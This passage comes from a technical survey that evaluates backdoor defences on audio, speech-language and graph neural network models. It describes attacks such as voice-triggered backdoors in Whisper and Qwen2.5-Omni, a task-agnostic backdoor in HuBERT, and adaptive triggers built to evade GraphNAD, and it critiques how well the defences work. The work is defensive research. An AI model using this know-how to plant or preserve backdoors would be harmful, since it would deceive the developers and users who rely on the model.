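CLP, which removes channels with unusually high bounds, changed no measure by more than 0.1 percentage points on any of the 12 backdoored audio models. It had clear effects on images in the same benchmark. It reduced the ASR of the input-specific SSBA attack from 99.92% to 2.50% with little loss of accuracy, and it reduced a patch attack's ASR from 94.86% to 13.37% but halved clean accuracy.

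Yu and colleagues do not explain the audio result. They report that their versions of Fine-Pruning and CLP work only on batch-normalisation layers, so both failed on their text model, which has none. A lack of these layers is unlikely to explain the audio result, because Fine-Pruning clearly changed the audio network, which suggests that the network has them.

More likely, though this is still a guess, no channel crossed CLP's threshold. This can happen in small layers even when the backdoor channels stand out, because several high bounds together raise the threshold. The backdoor could also rely on many channels with ordinary bounds, which no threshold would separate from the others.

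A defender can check for this by counting the channels that CLP removes. If the count is zero, CLP has not changed the model, and the next step is to lower the threshold and monitor clean accuracy. Unchanged clean accuracy does not show that the defence worked, because accuracy stays the same whether CLP removes only the backdoor or removes nothing.

Neural Cleanse has no audio results in BackdoorMBTI because the code required fixed-size inputs. Yu and colleagues still expected it to do well on other data types, since its basic assumption does not depend on images. The section on speaker identification below describes a later test.

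### Gradient-norm fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues got much worse results from plain fine-tuning. They used ten commands from the same kind of speech data, a ResNet that took spectrogram features as input, and 5% of the clean training data. They tested it against three attacks, two of which Yu and colleagues had also used.

| Attack | ASR after plain fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues | ASR after plain fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues |
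|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 0.32% | 100.00% |
| Style | 1.56% | 72.19% |

The networks and the number of commands differ, and the learning rates may too, so no single cause is certain. The networks' starting accuracies also differ, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding on images that fine-tuning stalled because the model already classified clean data well. Yu and colleagues' audio network started at about 88% accuracy and improved during fine-tuning, so it still had errors that could drive changes in its weights. The ResNet started at about 93% and did not improve. Whatever the cause, success with plain fine-tuning on one speech model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

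#### How the method works

Zhou and colleagues studied what distinguishes backdoor neurons in speech models by switching off one neuron at a time and measuring how the loss changed on clean and on triggered recordings. For triggered recordings, they measured the loss against the target label. They counted a neuron as part of the backdoor if the loss rose only for triggered recordings, and as a hybrid if it rose for both. This test requires the trigger, which an ordinary defender does not have.

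Zhou and colleagues then computed gradients on 50 clean recordings. For most recordings, the backdoor and hybrid neurons had larger gradients than the neurons that served only ordinary recognition. Zhu and colleagues had found no such difference in image models. Zhou and colleagues show the difference in audio for one architecture and two attacks, so it may not hold for audio models in general.

Their method, GN-FT, adds the length of the gradient to the ordinary classification loss $\mathcal L_{ce}$:

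$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{ce}(\theta)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{ce}(\theta)\rVert_2$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering the gradients should mainly affect the neurons where they are large, the ones the defender wants to weaken.

Computing the gradient of this loss directly involves second derivatives, one for each pair of weights. GN-FT approximates it with two ordinary gradients. For each batch of clean recordings, the algorithm takes these steps:

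1. Compute the gradient $g_1$ of $\mathcal L_{ce}$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Take a temporary step of length $r$ uphill, to $\theta'=\theta+r\,g_1/\lVert g_1\rVert_2$.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ at $\theta'$.
4. Return to $\theta$ and update it with $g=(1-\alpha)\,g_1+\alpha\,g_2$, where $\alpha=\lambda/r$.

Zhou and colleagues set $r=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.7$, which makes $\lambda=0.035$. In a simple example with one weight, the approximation matches the exact gradient. If $\mathcal L_{ce}=2\theta^2$ and $\theta=1$, then $g_1=4$. The temporary step moves $\theta$ to 1.05, where $g_2=4.2$, and the combined gradient is $0.3\times4+0.7\times4.2=4.14$. The exact gradient of $2\theta^2+0.035\times4\theta$ at $\theta=1$ is also 4.14.

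With $\alpha=1$, the update would use only $g_2$ and become standard sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique behind FT-SAM. GN-FT therefore combines plain fine-tuning with a variant of FT-SAM that lacks its extra emphasis on large weights. This may explain GN-FT's success better than the observation about gradients. If backdoor neurons already have larger gradients, plain fine-tuning should also change them most, yet it left the backdoors working. Zhou and colleagues did not test FT-SAM, so it is unclear whether speech models need their own method.

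#### Results

The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), then the average clean accuracy, both in per cent, on ten commands. The attacks differ between networks, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Network | Attacks | Before cleaning | Fine-Pruning | GN-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 91.72 / 94.54 | 25.04 / 31.62 | 9.73 / 90.40 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 5 | 94.85 / 94.78 | 79.57 / 70.85 | 10.85 / 87.11 |
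| Small convolutional network | 3 | 99.62 / 90.58 | 65.03 / 63.24 | 32.17 / 80.55 |
| KWT (transformer) | 2 | 96.02 / 91.32 | 20.18 / 71.51 | 16.60 / 84.26 |
| EAT (audio classifier) | 2 | 99.54 / 95.48 | 0.00 / 10.03 | 2.86 / 95.14 |

GN-FT did far better than Fine-Pruning, but Fine-Pruning's results were suspiciously poor. Fine-Pruning fine-tunes the model after pruning, yet the ResNet's accuracy fell to 32%, while plain fine-tuning kept it above 90%. This suggests that the pruning removed too much for fine-tuning to repair, and a gentler setting might have made the comparison closer. On EAT, Fine-Pruning's accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten commands, so the ASR of zero is not evidence that it removed the backdoor.

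On the small convolutional network, GN-FT still left an ASR of 23% for the ultrasonic trigger and 48% for the style attack. On a 30-command version of the ResNet, it did not lower the ASR of FlowMur, an attack that trains a separate model to generate its triggers. FlowMur's ASR was 41.31% before GN-FT and 42.40% after, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

GN-FT worked better with more clean data. With 2% of the training set, it left the ResNet with an accuracy of about 85% and an ASR between 6% and 12%, depending on the attack. With 10%, accuracy was about 93% and the ASR was between 1% and 5%. Zhou and colleagues don't report robust accuracy, so their cleaned models may share the weakness seen in BackdoorMBTI.

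### Speaker identification

In November 2026, Xiong and colleagues tested defences on networks that distinguish 251 speakers, compared with the few dozen words that speech-command networks distinguish. They used three-second recordings from one collection of audiobooks and one of celebrity interviews, and poisoned 5% of the training data.

Their trigger, GDBACK, is a filter that leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged but delays some frequencies more than others. With their settings, the delay works out at about 12 milliseconds near 4,000 Hz and about 0.1 milliseconds at the lowest frequencies. Listeners would struggle to notice it. A speech recogniser's word error rate, the share of words it gets wrong, rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%. The attack success rate was between 94.66% and 99.70% across three architectures and both collections.

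A search designed for images would have difficulty finding this trigger. Xiong and colleagues confirmed that the delay activates the backdoor by separating the timing of each frequency from its strength. The model classified 99.80% of recordings that kept only the altered timing as the target speaker, compared with 0.30% of those that kept only the altered strengths. A defender who searched for a fixed pattern in a spectrogram of strengths would therefore be examining the wrong feature. Two of the networks take spectral features as input, but they can probably still detect the trigger because a 12-millisecond delay moves energy near 4,000 Hz by about one slice of a typical spectrogram.

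Xiong and colleagues tried three image defences on ECAPA-TDNN, a common speaker-recognition network that reads spectral features:

- Neural Cleanse gave the true target speaker an anomaly index of 1.71, below the usual threshold of 2. Several other speakers had similar or higher values, so a lower threshold would have flagged innocent classes too.
- Fine-tuning for 50 epochs on 5% of the clean training data had little effect. The ASR fell slightly on the audiobook recordings and stayed almost the same on the interviews, while clean accuracy on the interviews gradually improved.
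- Pruning the least active neurons lowered the ASR substantially only when it also caused a clear loss of clean accuracy.

Xiong and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on only one model and do not state whether the mask covered the waveform or the spectral features. They also did not test it on a speaker model with a simple added sound as its trigger, so the failure could come from this unusual trigger or from a search that works badly on speaker models in general. With 251 classes, some clean classes are also bound to have small masks by chance.

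The fine-tuning result is more informative because fine-tuning makes no assumption about the form of the trigger. It adds to Zhou and colleagues' evidence that plain fine-tuning can leave an audio backdoor almost intact. Xiong and colleagues did not try a stronger form of fine-tuning, such as GN-FT or FT-SAM.

### Whisper and a speech-language model

Large speech models are harder to evaluate with the usual measures because they produce text. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues studied backdoors in Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and in Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio directly. The trigger was one person's natural voice. When that person spoke, the model replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase. The attacker did not need to add any sound to the recording, so a defender had none to reconstruct.

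Krčo and colleagues cleaned the models by fine-tuning them on ordinary speech with correct transcripts. The speech came from either VoxPopuli (European Parliament speeches) or VoxCeleb (celebrity interviews). They used two versions of the VoxCeleb data, one with recordings of the target speaker and one without. The table gives the share of the target speaker's recordings that still produced the fixed phrase.

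| Model and target speaker | Before cleaning | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the speaker | VoxCeleb with the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely, even when the training speech was unrelated to the target. For Qwen, it worked reliably only when the data included the target speaker. Fine-tuning on parliamentary speeches, for example, barely affected the backdoor tied to Naomi Watts's voice. A defender normally doesn't know who the target speaker is, so the last column shows what is possible rather than what a defender should expect.

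These results cover only two speakers, and Krčo and colleagues could not explain why the results differed between them. They do not report how accurately the cleaned models transcribe other speech. They trained a backdoor to survive voice anonymisation, a run-time defence that disguises the speaker. In Whisper, it worked on 74% of Dev Patel's disguised recordings and 99% of Naomi Watts's. They did not try to build a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, so the result of fine-tuning Whisper applies only to attackers who did not prepare for that defence.

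A Whisper user may notice signs of a backdoor by checking the model's accuracy on ordinary speech. In a model with a backdoor for another speaker's voice, the word error rate rose from 6.69% to 13.24% on FLEURS, a multilingual speech collection that the attackers had not trained on. On audiobooks, which they had used in training, it rose only from 3.46% to 4.15%. A user who suspects a modified copy of a public model could compare it with the original on several kinds of speech. A higher error rate would not prove a backdoor, since careless fine-tuning can also raise it.

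### Acoustic foundation models

Many speech systems start from an acoustic foundation model, a large network that learns general features of sound from unlabelled recordings. A developer then adds a small network for a task such as transcription or speaker identification. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted a backdoor in HuBERT, a foundation model with 95 million weights, without knowing what task the developer would choose.

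When a background sound such as a siren is present, Yun and colleagues' backdoor makes the model produce nearly the same features whatever the person says. Any system built on the model then performs badly, but the backdoor has no target label. Yun and colleagues considered several defences designed for image and text foundation models but rejected them, partly because those defences assume that the backdoor targets one class. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD rely on the same assumption.

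ASR doesn't apply here, so Yun and colleagues measured the word error rate with and without the siren. Like robust accuracy, this shows whether the system's output is correct. They also tested the siren on a model without a backdoor, a comparison that BackdoorMBTI lacks. The siren raised that model's error rate only from 11.4% to 14.4%, but it raised the backdoored model's from 11.4% to 98.4%, even though the developer had already fine-tuned the backdoored model for transcription on ten hours of clean recordings.

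Fine-Pruning offered a poor trade:

| Share pruned | Word error rate without the siren | Word error rate with the siren |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

At the highest setting, the error rate on ordinary speech doubled, and the siren still made the system much worse.

Longer fine-tuning worked better. Yun and colleagues increased the number of updates from 25,000 to 80,000 and combined four batches of data in each, or about 12.8 times as much training. With at least 80 hours of labelled speech, the error rate with the siren fell below 20%, close to that of a model without a backdoor.

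Planting the backdoor with 200 hours of speech instead of 100 restored some of its effect when the defender had 60 hours of labelled speech or less, but not when the defender had more. The amount of labelled speech a defender needs may therefore depend on how much speech the attacker used, which the defender cannot know.

This defence is also limited to tasks with plenty of labelled data and to developers who retrain the whole network. Yun and colleagues note that developers usually retrain the whole network only for transcription. For other tasks, they often train just the small network on top, which leaves the backdoored features unchanged.

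### Reusing one part of a speech system

Users also combine parts from different sources. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) examined how much danger each part carries in a system with three components: an audio encoder (WavLM Large), a small connector network, and a language model (TinyLlama) that writes the answer. The trigger was a typewriter click, which made the system either output a fixed sentence as the transcript or describe the speaker as angry. For transcription, the click worked only if it recurred throughout the recording.

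They ran three kinds of experiment. In the first, they kept one part clean and frozen and trained the other two on poisoned data. This did not protect the system, and the ASR was still between 84% and 99%. In the second, they trained one part on poisoned data and kept the other two clean and frozen. In the third, they took one part from a fully backdoored system, froze it, and trained the other two on clean data, which resembles a developer downloading a backdoored component. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for the second and third kinds of experiment.

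| Part | Only this part trained on poisoned data: transcription | Same: emotion | Backdoored part reused, others trained on clean data: transcription | Same: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9 | 90.1 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Connector | 59.0 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Language model | 0.0 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 17.2 |

The encoder can carry a backdoor almost by itself. But training the other parts on clean data removed the transcription backdoor in every case, and the emotion backdoor remained strong only when it came from the encoder. Fortier and colleagues repeated the encoder test with backdoors for the speaker's age and gender, and neither backdoor persisted.

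To find the reason, they compared the features of each recording with and without the click. In the transcription system, the backdoored encoder separated the two sharply, with a cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the features point in the same direction). After the cleanly trained connector, they were almost identical again. For emotion recognition, the similarity recovered only to 0.93, so part of the trigger's effect still reached the language model.

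Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training corrects a backdoor more easily when its output clearly contradicts the right answer. A fixed sentence is plainly a wrong transcript, whereas "angry" can be a plausible description of an ambiguous voice. The system without a backdoor recognised emotions correctly only about 61% of the time, which fits this explanation. Some of the 17% to 19% in the last column may therefore be ordinary mistakes, but Fortier and colleagues do not report how often a system without a backdoor calls the same recordings angry.

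Training only the parts around a downloaded audio encoder is therefore not a dependable way to clean the system, particularly when the labels are a matter of judgement. The encoder needs cleaning or replacing too. Fortier and colleagues did not test how much fine-tuning on clean data a backdoored encoder would need, but the HuBERT experiments suggest that it could take tens of hours of labelled speech.

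## Applying these defences to graph models

Graph neural networks (GNNs) differ from image classifiers even more than audio models do, and researchers have tried few model-level defences on them. Nearly all the tests used models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules or proteins. Models that classify single nodes, such as the members of a social network, have their own defences, most of which act on the data instead of the model.

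### What breaks when the input is a graph

Neural Cleanse's mask requires inputs of a fixed size, but graphs vary in size. Graphs in AIDS, a standard collection of 2,000 molecules, average about 16 nodes, while those in COLLAB, a collection of scientific collaboration networks, average about 73. A mask fitted to one graph has too many or too few entries for a graph of a different size. Padding the graphs to equal size would not help, because the numbering of the nodes is arbitrary.

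Edges are a further difficulty because they are either present or absent. A trigger found by following gradients may stop working once its edges are rounded to 0 or 1. Leaving edges out of the search is also risky because, as Lin, Li and Wang point out in *MADE* (2024), an attacker can rewire a graph without changing any node's features.

Clean data are also scarcer for graphs. The graph collections that Lin and colleagues compare with CIFAR-10 each contain 600 to 2,000 graphs. A defender with 5% of CIFAR-10's training set has 2,500 images. The same share of ENZYMES, a collection of 600 proteins in six classes, is 30 graphs, or about five per class.

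Many GNNs have only two or three layers, which are enough for each node to receive information from much of a small graph. This leaves few layers to compare for methods such as NAD, and few places to split the network for methods such as FeatureRE and BTI-DBF, which divide it into an early and a late part.

### The outlier test cannot flag a two-class model

Many graph datasets have two classes, for example toxic and harmless molecules. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index is useless for such models, whatever the search finds. Let the two reconstructed triggers have sizes $s_1<s_2$. The median is the midpoint between them, so both lie at the same distance from it, $(s_2-s_1)/2$. The median absolute deviation is that distance too, and the index is

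$$A=\frac{(s_2-s_1)/2}{1.4826\times(s_2-s_1)/2}=\frac{1}{1.4826}\approx0.67.$$

Neural Cleanse flags a model as backdoored when the anomaly index computed from its reverse-engineered trigger sizes exceeds 2. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* proves that every two-class model passes as clean, because any two different sizes give an index of 0.67. For example, sizes of 1 and 100 give the same index as sizes of 99 and 100.

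With three classes, as in COLLAB, the index can exceed 2, but it is unreliable. The median is the middle trigger size, and the median absolute deviation is the smaller of the gaps between it and the other two sizes. If the trigger sizes are 10, 70 and 100, the smallest has an index of $60/(1.4826\times30)=1.35$, so the model passes. With sizes of 90, 99 and 100, the index is $9/1.4826=6.1$, so the rule flags the model even though its triggers are nearly the same size.

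A defender can still reconstruct triggers for a two-class model but needs another way to judge them. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, propose a statistic called expected transferability, which measures how well a change found for one input works on others. They report that one threshold works across classification tasks and search methods, and the defender needs no clean reference models. The graph experiment below instead compared whole distributions of trigger sizes.

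### Neural Cleanse rebuilt for graphs

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) introduced GTA, an input-specific attack that later defence papers often test against. GTA replaces a small part of a graph with another subgraph that has the same number of nodes. A trained generator adapts the new subgraph's edges and node features to each graph. Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to test whether a defender could find such a backdoor.

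They replaced the size of the mask with the cost of a substitution. If the trigger $g_t$ has nodes $v_1,\dots,v_n$ and takes the place of a subgraph $g$ with nodes $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the cost is

$$\Delta(g_t,g)=\big\lVert X_{v_1}\uplus\dots\uplus X_{v_n}-X_{u_1}\uplus\dots\uplus X_{u_n}\big\rVert_1$$

where $X$ holds a node's connections as well as its ordinary features, and $\uplus$ joins the lists end to end. Suppose that the connections are the node's row in the adjacency matrix, and that a triangle replaces three nodes in a row. The triangle has one extra edge, which appears in the rows of both its end nodes and adds 2 to the cost. If one node's feature also changes from 0 to 1, the total is 3. The balance between edges and features therefore depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying them all by ten would make the same feature change cost five times as much as an edge.

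For each class $y$, the defender then looks for the cheapest trigger that moves every graph from the other classes into $y$:

$$\min_{g_t}\sum_{G\in D_{\setminus y}}\;\min_{g\in G}\;\Delta(g_t,g)\quad\text{with}\quad f(G\ominus g\oplus g_t)=y$$

Here $D_{\setminus y}$ is the set of clean graphs outside class $y$, $f$ is the model, and $G\ominus g\oplus g_t$ is the graph after the trigger $g_t$ replaces the subgraph $g$. The inner minimum is taken over the subgraphs that could be replaced, so the trigger needs no fixed position.

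Xi and colleagues ran the search with three definitions of a trigger. The strictest requires the trigger to have the same edges and features in every graph. A looser one requires the same edges but lets the features adapt to each graph, and the loosest lets both adapt.

#### How to read the test

Xi and colleagues used a GNN pretrained on one collection of molecules and then adapted to recognise toxic ones, with classes 0 and 1. They took 100 graphs from each class, and the search gave a cost for every graph. They then compared the costs of reaching class 1, the attacker's target, with the costs of reaching class 0, using a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions.

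Xi and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the target class has the lower costs, as it would in a backdoored model. A small p-value therefore suggests the model is clean, while a large one means only that the costs are compatible with a backdoor. This is easy to misread because the null hypothesis is usually that nothing is wrong, so a small p-value indicates a problem.

To compute the p-value, the test finds the share of graphs that can reach each class at or below a given cost. The test statistic is the largest amount by which the target's share falls below the other class's share, across all costs. If the target is easier to reach, its share is never the smaller of the two. Suppose the costs are 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the target and 8, 9, 10 and 11 for the other class. The statistic is then 0 and $p=1$. If we swap the two sets of costs, every graph can reach the other class at a cost of 5 and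 none can reach the target, so the statistic is 1 and $p=1/70\approx0.014$.

The table gives the p-values. BL-I and BL-II are two simpler attacks that use the same trigger for every graph.

| Trigger the search looks for | Clean model | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same edges and features in every graph | $2.6\times10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Same edges, adapted features | $5.8\times10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3\times10^{-13}$ |
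| Adapted edges and features | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3\times10^{-4}$ |

The simpler attacks gave p-values of 0.08 or more with every definition. GTA's were below 0.001, like the clean model's, so the search could not distinguish the GTA model from the clean one. Xi and colleagues suggest that Neural Cleanse relies on all triggered inputs sharing one shortcut, whereas a GTA model may have a separate shortcut for each graph.

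This explains the first row better than the last, where the search could also adapt the whole trigger to each graph. Costs fell for both classes as the definition loosened, and ordinary adversarial changes may have hidden the backdoor's effect. Unlike UNICORN and FeatureRE, the graph search has no constraint against such changes.

Even for the simpler attacks, the result does not establish a working detector. If a clean model's two classes were equally easy to reach, the p-value would be above 0.08 about 92% of the time, and the model would look backdoored. The clean model here did not look backdoored because class 1 tended to be harder to reach than class 0. A defender who didn't know the target class would have to test class 0 as well, and might then flag the same clean model. The experiment also used only one clean model and one model per attack, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

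### Fine-tuning and plain distillation

Cleaning a GNN does not require knowing what the trigger looks like. Before designing GraphNAD, Zhang and colleagues measured how much clean data simpler methods need. They used GTA backdoors in models trained on PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 proteins in two classes. In plain distillation, the student model imitates the internal values of a fine-tuned copy, without using attention maps. The three architectures differ in how a node combines its neighbours' features: a graph convolutional network (GCN) weights them by the number of connections, a graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights, and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the features up.

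The average attack success rate (ASR) before cleaning was 93.88%. The table gives the ASR afterwards, in per cent.

| Clean data | GCN, fine-tuning | GCN, distillation | GAT, fine-tuning | GAT, distillation | GIN, fine-tuning | GIN, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.37 | 72.47 | 85.98 | 79.46 | 42.45 | 41.08 |
| 10% | 79.72 | 69.58 | 63.34 | 52.02 | 35.82 | 30.87 |
| 15% | 72.09 | 47.70 | 58.38 | 31.58 | 27.34 | 23.44 |
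| 20% | 63.42 | 59.21 | 38.93 | 23.49 | 22.86 | 20.95 |

Fine-tuning with 20% of the data, or about 223 proteins, still left an ASR of 63% on the GCN and 23% on the GIN. Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning needs 20% clean data, and distillation 15%, to bring the ASR below 25%, but that is true only of the GIN. On the GCN, neither method brought the ASR close to 25%, and distillation did worse with 20% of the data than with 15%.

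The GIN's lower ASR came with lower accuracy. After fine-tuning with 5% of the data, it classified 59.65% of clean proteins correctly. A model that gave every protein the most common label would do about as well, because one class makes up 59.6% of the collection.

### GraphNAD

On images, NAD compares where two networks respond most strongly, using maps with one number per position. Zhang and colleagues point out that such maps suit data in which a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, but ignore how nodes are connected. One can still compute a number for each node by summing its squared outputs over all channels, but an atom at the end of a chain would then count as much as one that links several parts of a molecule.

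GraphNAD therefore multiplies each node's number by its degree, the number of edges it has, divided by the highest degree in the graph:

$$\mathcal A(F^l)=\frac{D}{\max(D)}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F^{l(i)}|^p$$

$D$ lists the degrees of the nodes, and $F^{l(i)}$ holds the outputs of channel $i$ in layer $l$. For example, if three nodes in a row have two-channel outputs of (1, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 0), and $p=2$, the sums are 2, 2 and 9. The end nodes have half the degree of the middle one, so their sums are halved and the map is (1, 2, 4.5). The defender computes the map for teacher and student on the same graph, scales both maps to length 1 and penalises the distance between them, as in NAD. Graphs can differ in size because the method never compares maps from different graphs.

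With little clean data, matching the maps may not be enough. GraphNAD also compares how the features change between each pair of layers, using the direction of the change:

$$R^{ij}=\frac{F^i-F^j}{\lVert F^i-F^j\rVert_2}$$

The defence measures the difference between teacher and student with a sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance projects both sets of values onto lines, sorts them along each line and averages the squared gaps between values of the same rank. A three-layer network has three pairs of layers to compare. The objective also includes the ordinary classification loss on the clean graphs.

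In an ablation, training without either of these terms left an ASR of 38.66%. The attention term alone reduced it to 3.61%, and the relation term alone to 10.31%. Clean accuracy was near 90% in all three cases. Using both terms gave an ASR of 0.62% and an accuracy of 97.50%.

#### Results and baselines

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphNAD on GINs with 3% clean data. The next table compares it with three other defences. ABL, the only one of the three adapted from images, sets aside training examples whose loss falls unusually fast and trains the model to forget them. Prune removes edges between dissimilar nodes. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on randomly altered copies of each input, so it is a run-time defence that leaves the model unchanged.

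Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy, both as percentages averaged over three attacks. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that assigns every graph the most common label.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | Prune | Randomised smoothing | GraphNAD | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 78.2 / 71.6 | 31.3 / 64.6 | 72.6 / 57.7 | 85.3 / 56.9 | 1.5 / 71.1 | 59.6 |
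| COLLAB | 83.8 / 79.9 | 16.3 / 69.6 | 25.2 / 64.9 | 57.0 / 70.2 | 0.6 / 75.6 | 52.0 |
| AIDS | 86.1 / 98.4 | 13.9 / 82.3 | 63.8 / 70.7 | 42.1 / 92.3 | 0.6 / 98.5 | 80.0 |
| Fingerprint | 96.9 / 61.0 | 28.3 / 46.8 | 80.0 / 42.6 | 63.7 / 50.7 | 1.8 / 59.4 | 32.4 |

After GraphNAD was applied, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% in all 12 tests, and accuracy fell by less than six percentage points. With only 1% clean data, the ASR was still below 10%. The method also worked on GCNs, where plain fine-tuning had done worst. But the test sets are small. The ASR of 1.47% on PROTEINS matches one success in 68 triggered graphs, and with so few graphs the true rate could be as high as about 8%.

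Zhang and colleagues do not report robust accuracy, but this matters less for two-class models. If such a model does not give a triggered graph the target label, it must give the graph its true label. A low ASR on PROTEINS and AIDS, which have two classes, therefore means that the model classifies nearly all triggered graphs correctly. On COLLAB and Fingerprint, which have three and four classes, a model with a low ASR could still give triggered graphs a wrong label other than the target.

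The baselines are weak. On PROTEINS, Prune and randomised smoothing did worse on clean graphs than a model that always predicts the most common label. ABL may fail because GNNs do not reliably learn backdoors faster than ordinary examples. Lin and colleagues put GTA triggers in 10% of the training graphs and measured how many of the graphs ABL set aside were poisoned. The share was about 90% or more on two datasets, but 34% on AIDS and 10% on a variant of PROTEINS, which is no better than picking at random. They also state that ANP performs poorly on graphs. GraphNAD's main comparison does not include ANP, I-BAU or FT-SAM, so it does not show whether a stronger image method would do as well as GraphNAD.

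#### Other data and an adaptive attacker

Zhang and colleagues then cleaned the AIDS models using two other public sets of molecules in place of the original data. The ASR was below 9% in five of six tests and 18.04% in the sixth. Clean accuracy depended heavily on the attack and the replacement data. It was 95.59% in the best case but only 81% to 82% in three others, barely above the 80% that a model would get by always predicting the most common label.

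They also built an adaptive version of GTA that trains the triggers to make the backdoored model's attention maps resemble a clean model's, which leaves GraphNAD less to correct.

| Dataset | Adaptive GTA before cleaning, ASR / clean accuracy | After GraphNAD |
|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 91.25 / 75.79 | 5.00 / 65.79 |
| COLLAB | 95.80 / 78.24 | 0.00 / 66.00 |
| AIDS | 97.94 / 99.12 | 0.52 / 98.24 |
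| Fingerprint | 100.00 / 59.86 | 7.86 / 58.80 |

The attack success rate stayed below 10%, but clean accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on COLLAB. Zhang and colleagues call the accuracy losses minimal, but that is true only for the other two datasets. They designed GraphNAD for three-layer networks and warn that it may do worse on networks with fewer layers.

### GCleaner: reconstructing a graph trigger and unlearning it

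GCleaner, an earlier method from largely the same group, combines trigger reconstruction with cleaning. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first method for removing backdoors from GNNs. GCleaner avoids several of the problems in the graph version of Neural Cleanse.

GCleaner inserts the trigger by replacing the least important nodes, which it finds with GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates how much each node contributes to a prediction. A small network generates the trigger's node features and edges. It rounds the edges to 0 or 1 when it builds the graph but uses the unrounded values to compute gradients, so the search for a trigger can still move in small steps.

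The search has no target label. It looks for a trigger that makes different graphs produce nearly the same output, because a backdoor should override whatever else a graph contains. With the sign corrected, since the printed formula would reward low similarity, the objective for a batch $B$ is

$$\min\sum_{p\in B}\sum_{q\in B}\max\big(0,\;T-\cos(F(G'_p),F(G'_q))\big)$$

where $G'_p$ is graph $p$ with the generated trigger, $F$ is the model's output and $T$ is the similarity that the search aims for. In the researchers' measurements with real triggers, the average similarity was 0.79 to 0.91 in backdoored models and 0.42 in a clean one. GCleaner does not compare classes, so it works on two-class models, but it also doesn't say whether a model has a backdoor.

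GCleaner then trains the model to ignore the trigger:

$$\lVert F(G')-F(G)\rVert_2^2+\lVert F(G)-F_{\text{teacher}}(G)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term makes the logits the same with and without the trigger. The second keeps the logits on clean graphs close to those of a fine-tuned teacher. A third compares each layer's maps of the nodes that influence the prediction.

With 3% clean data, GCleaner reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 6.88% in 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and clean accuracy fell by less than three points. The accuracy result means little for Bitcoin, one of the four datasets, because the models scored only 68% to 70% before cleaning. Since 72% of the graphs belong to one class, always predicting that class would have been more accurate.

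GCleaner removes backdoors much better when GNNExplainer chooses the trigger's position than when the position is random. On the AIDS dataset, triggers in random positions activated the backdoor on 82% to 100% of graphs, yet unlearning them left an ASR of 15% to 31%. With GNNExplainer's positions, the ASR fell to between 2% and 7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the random search finds naturally occurring changes that do not represent the backdoor. However, by their similarity scores, the triggers in random positions were closer to the original in the model's features for three of the four attacks, which fits this explanation poorly.

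When other public datasets replaced the AIDS graphs, the ASR was 9% to 13% and accuracy was 88% to 93%. An attacker who trained the model to give triggered graphs dissimilar features could not keep both a high ASR and high clean accuracy, but GCleaner did not completely remove the backdoor from such models.

The GCleaner and GraphNAD papers report different results for the same baseline defences, although both use GINs, poison 5% of the training data and set the trigger size to 20% of the average graph size. Against GTA on AIDS, ABL left an ASR of 55.10% in the GCleaner paper and 9.88% in the GraphNAD paper. Against GTA on COLLAB, randomised smoothing left an ASR of 45.37% in one and 99.51% in the other. The results for GCleaner and GraphNAD themselves are much more consistent, but they come from overlapping teams, so an independent test would be very useful.

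### Fine-Pruning and longer retraining

In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) tested Fine-Pruning against their own attack, which plants several triggers in one model, each with its own target label. The attack attaches these triggers to a graph without removing any of the graph's nodes. In one experiment, all ten classes were targets, which would defeat any search for a single unusual class.

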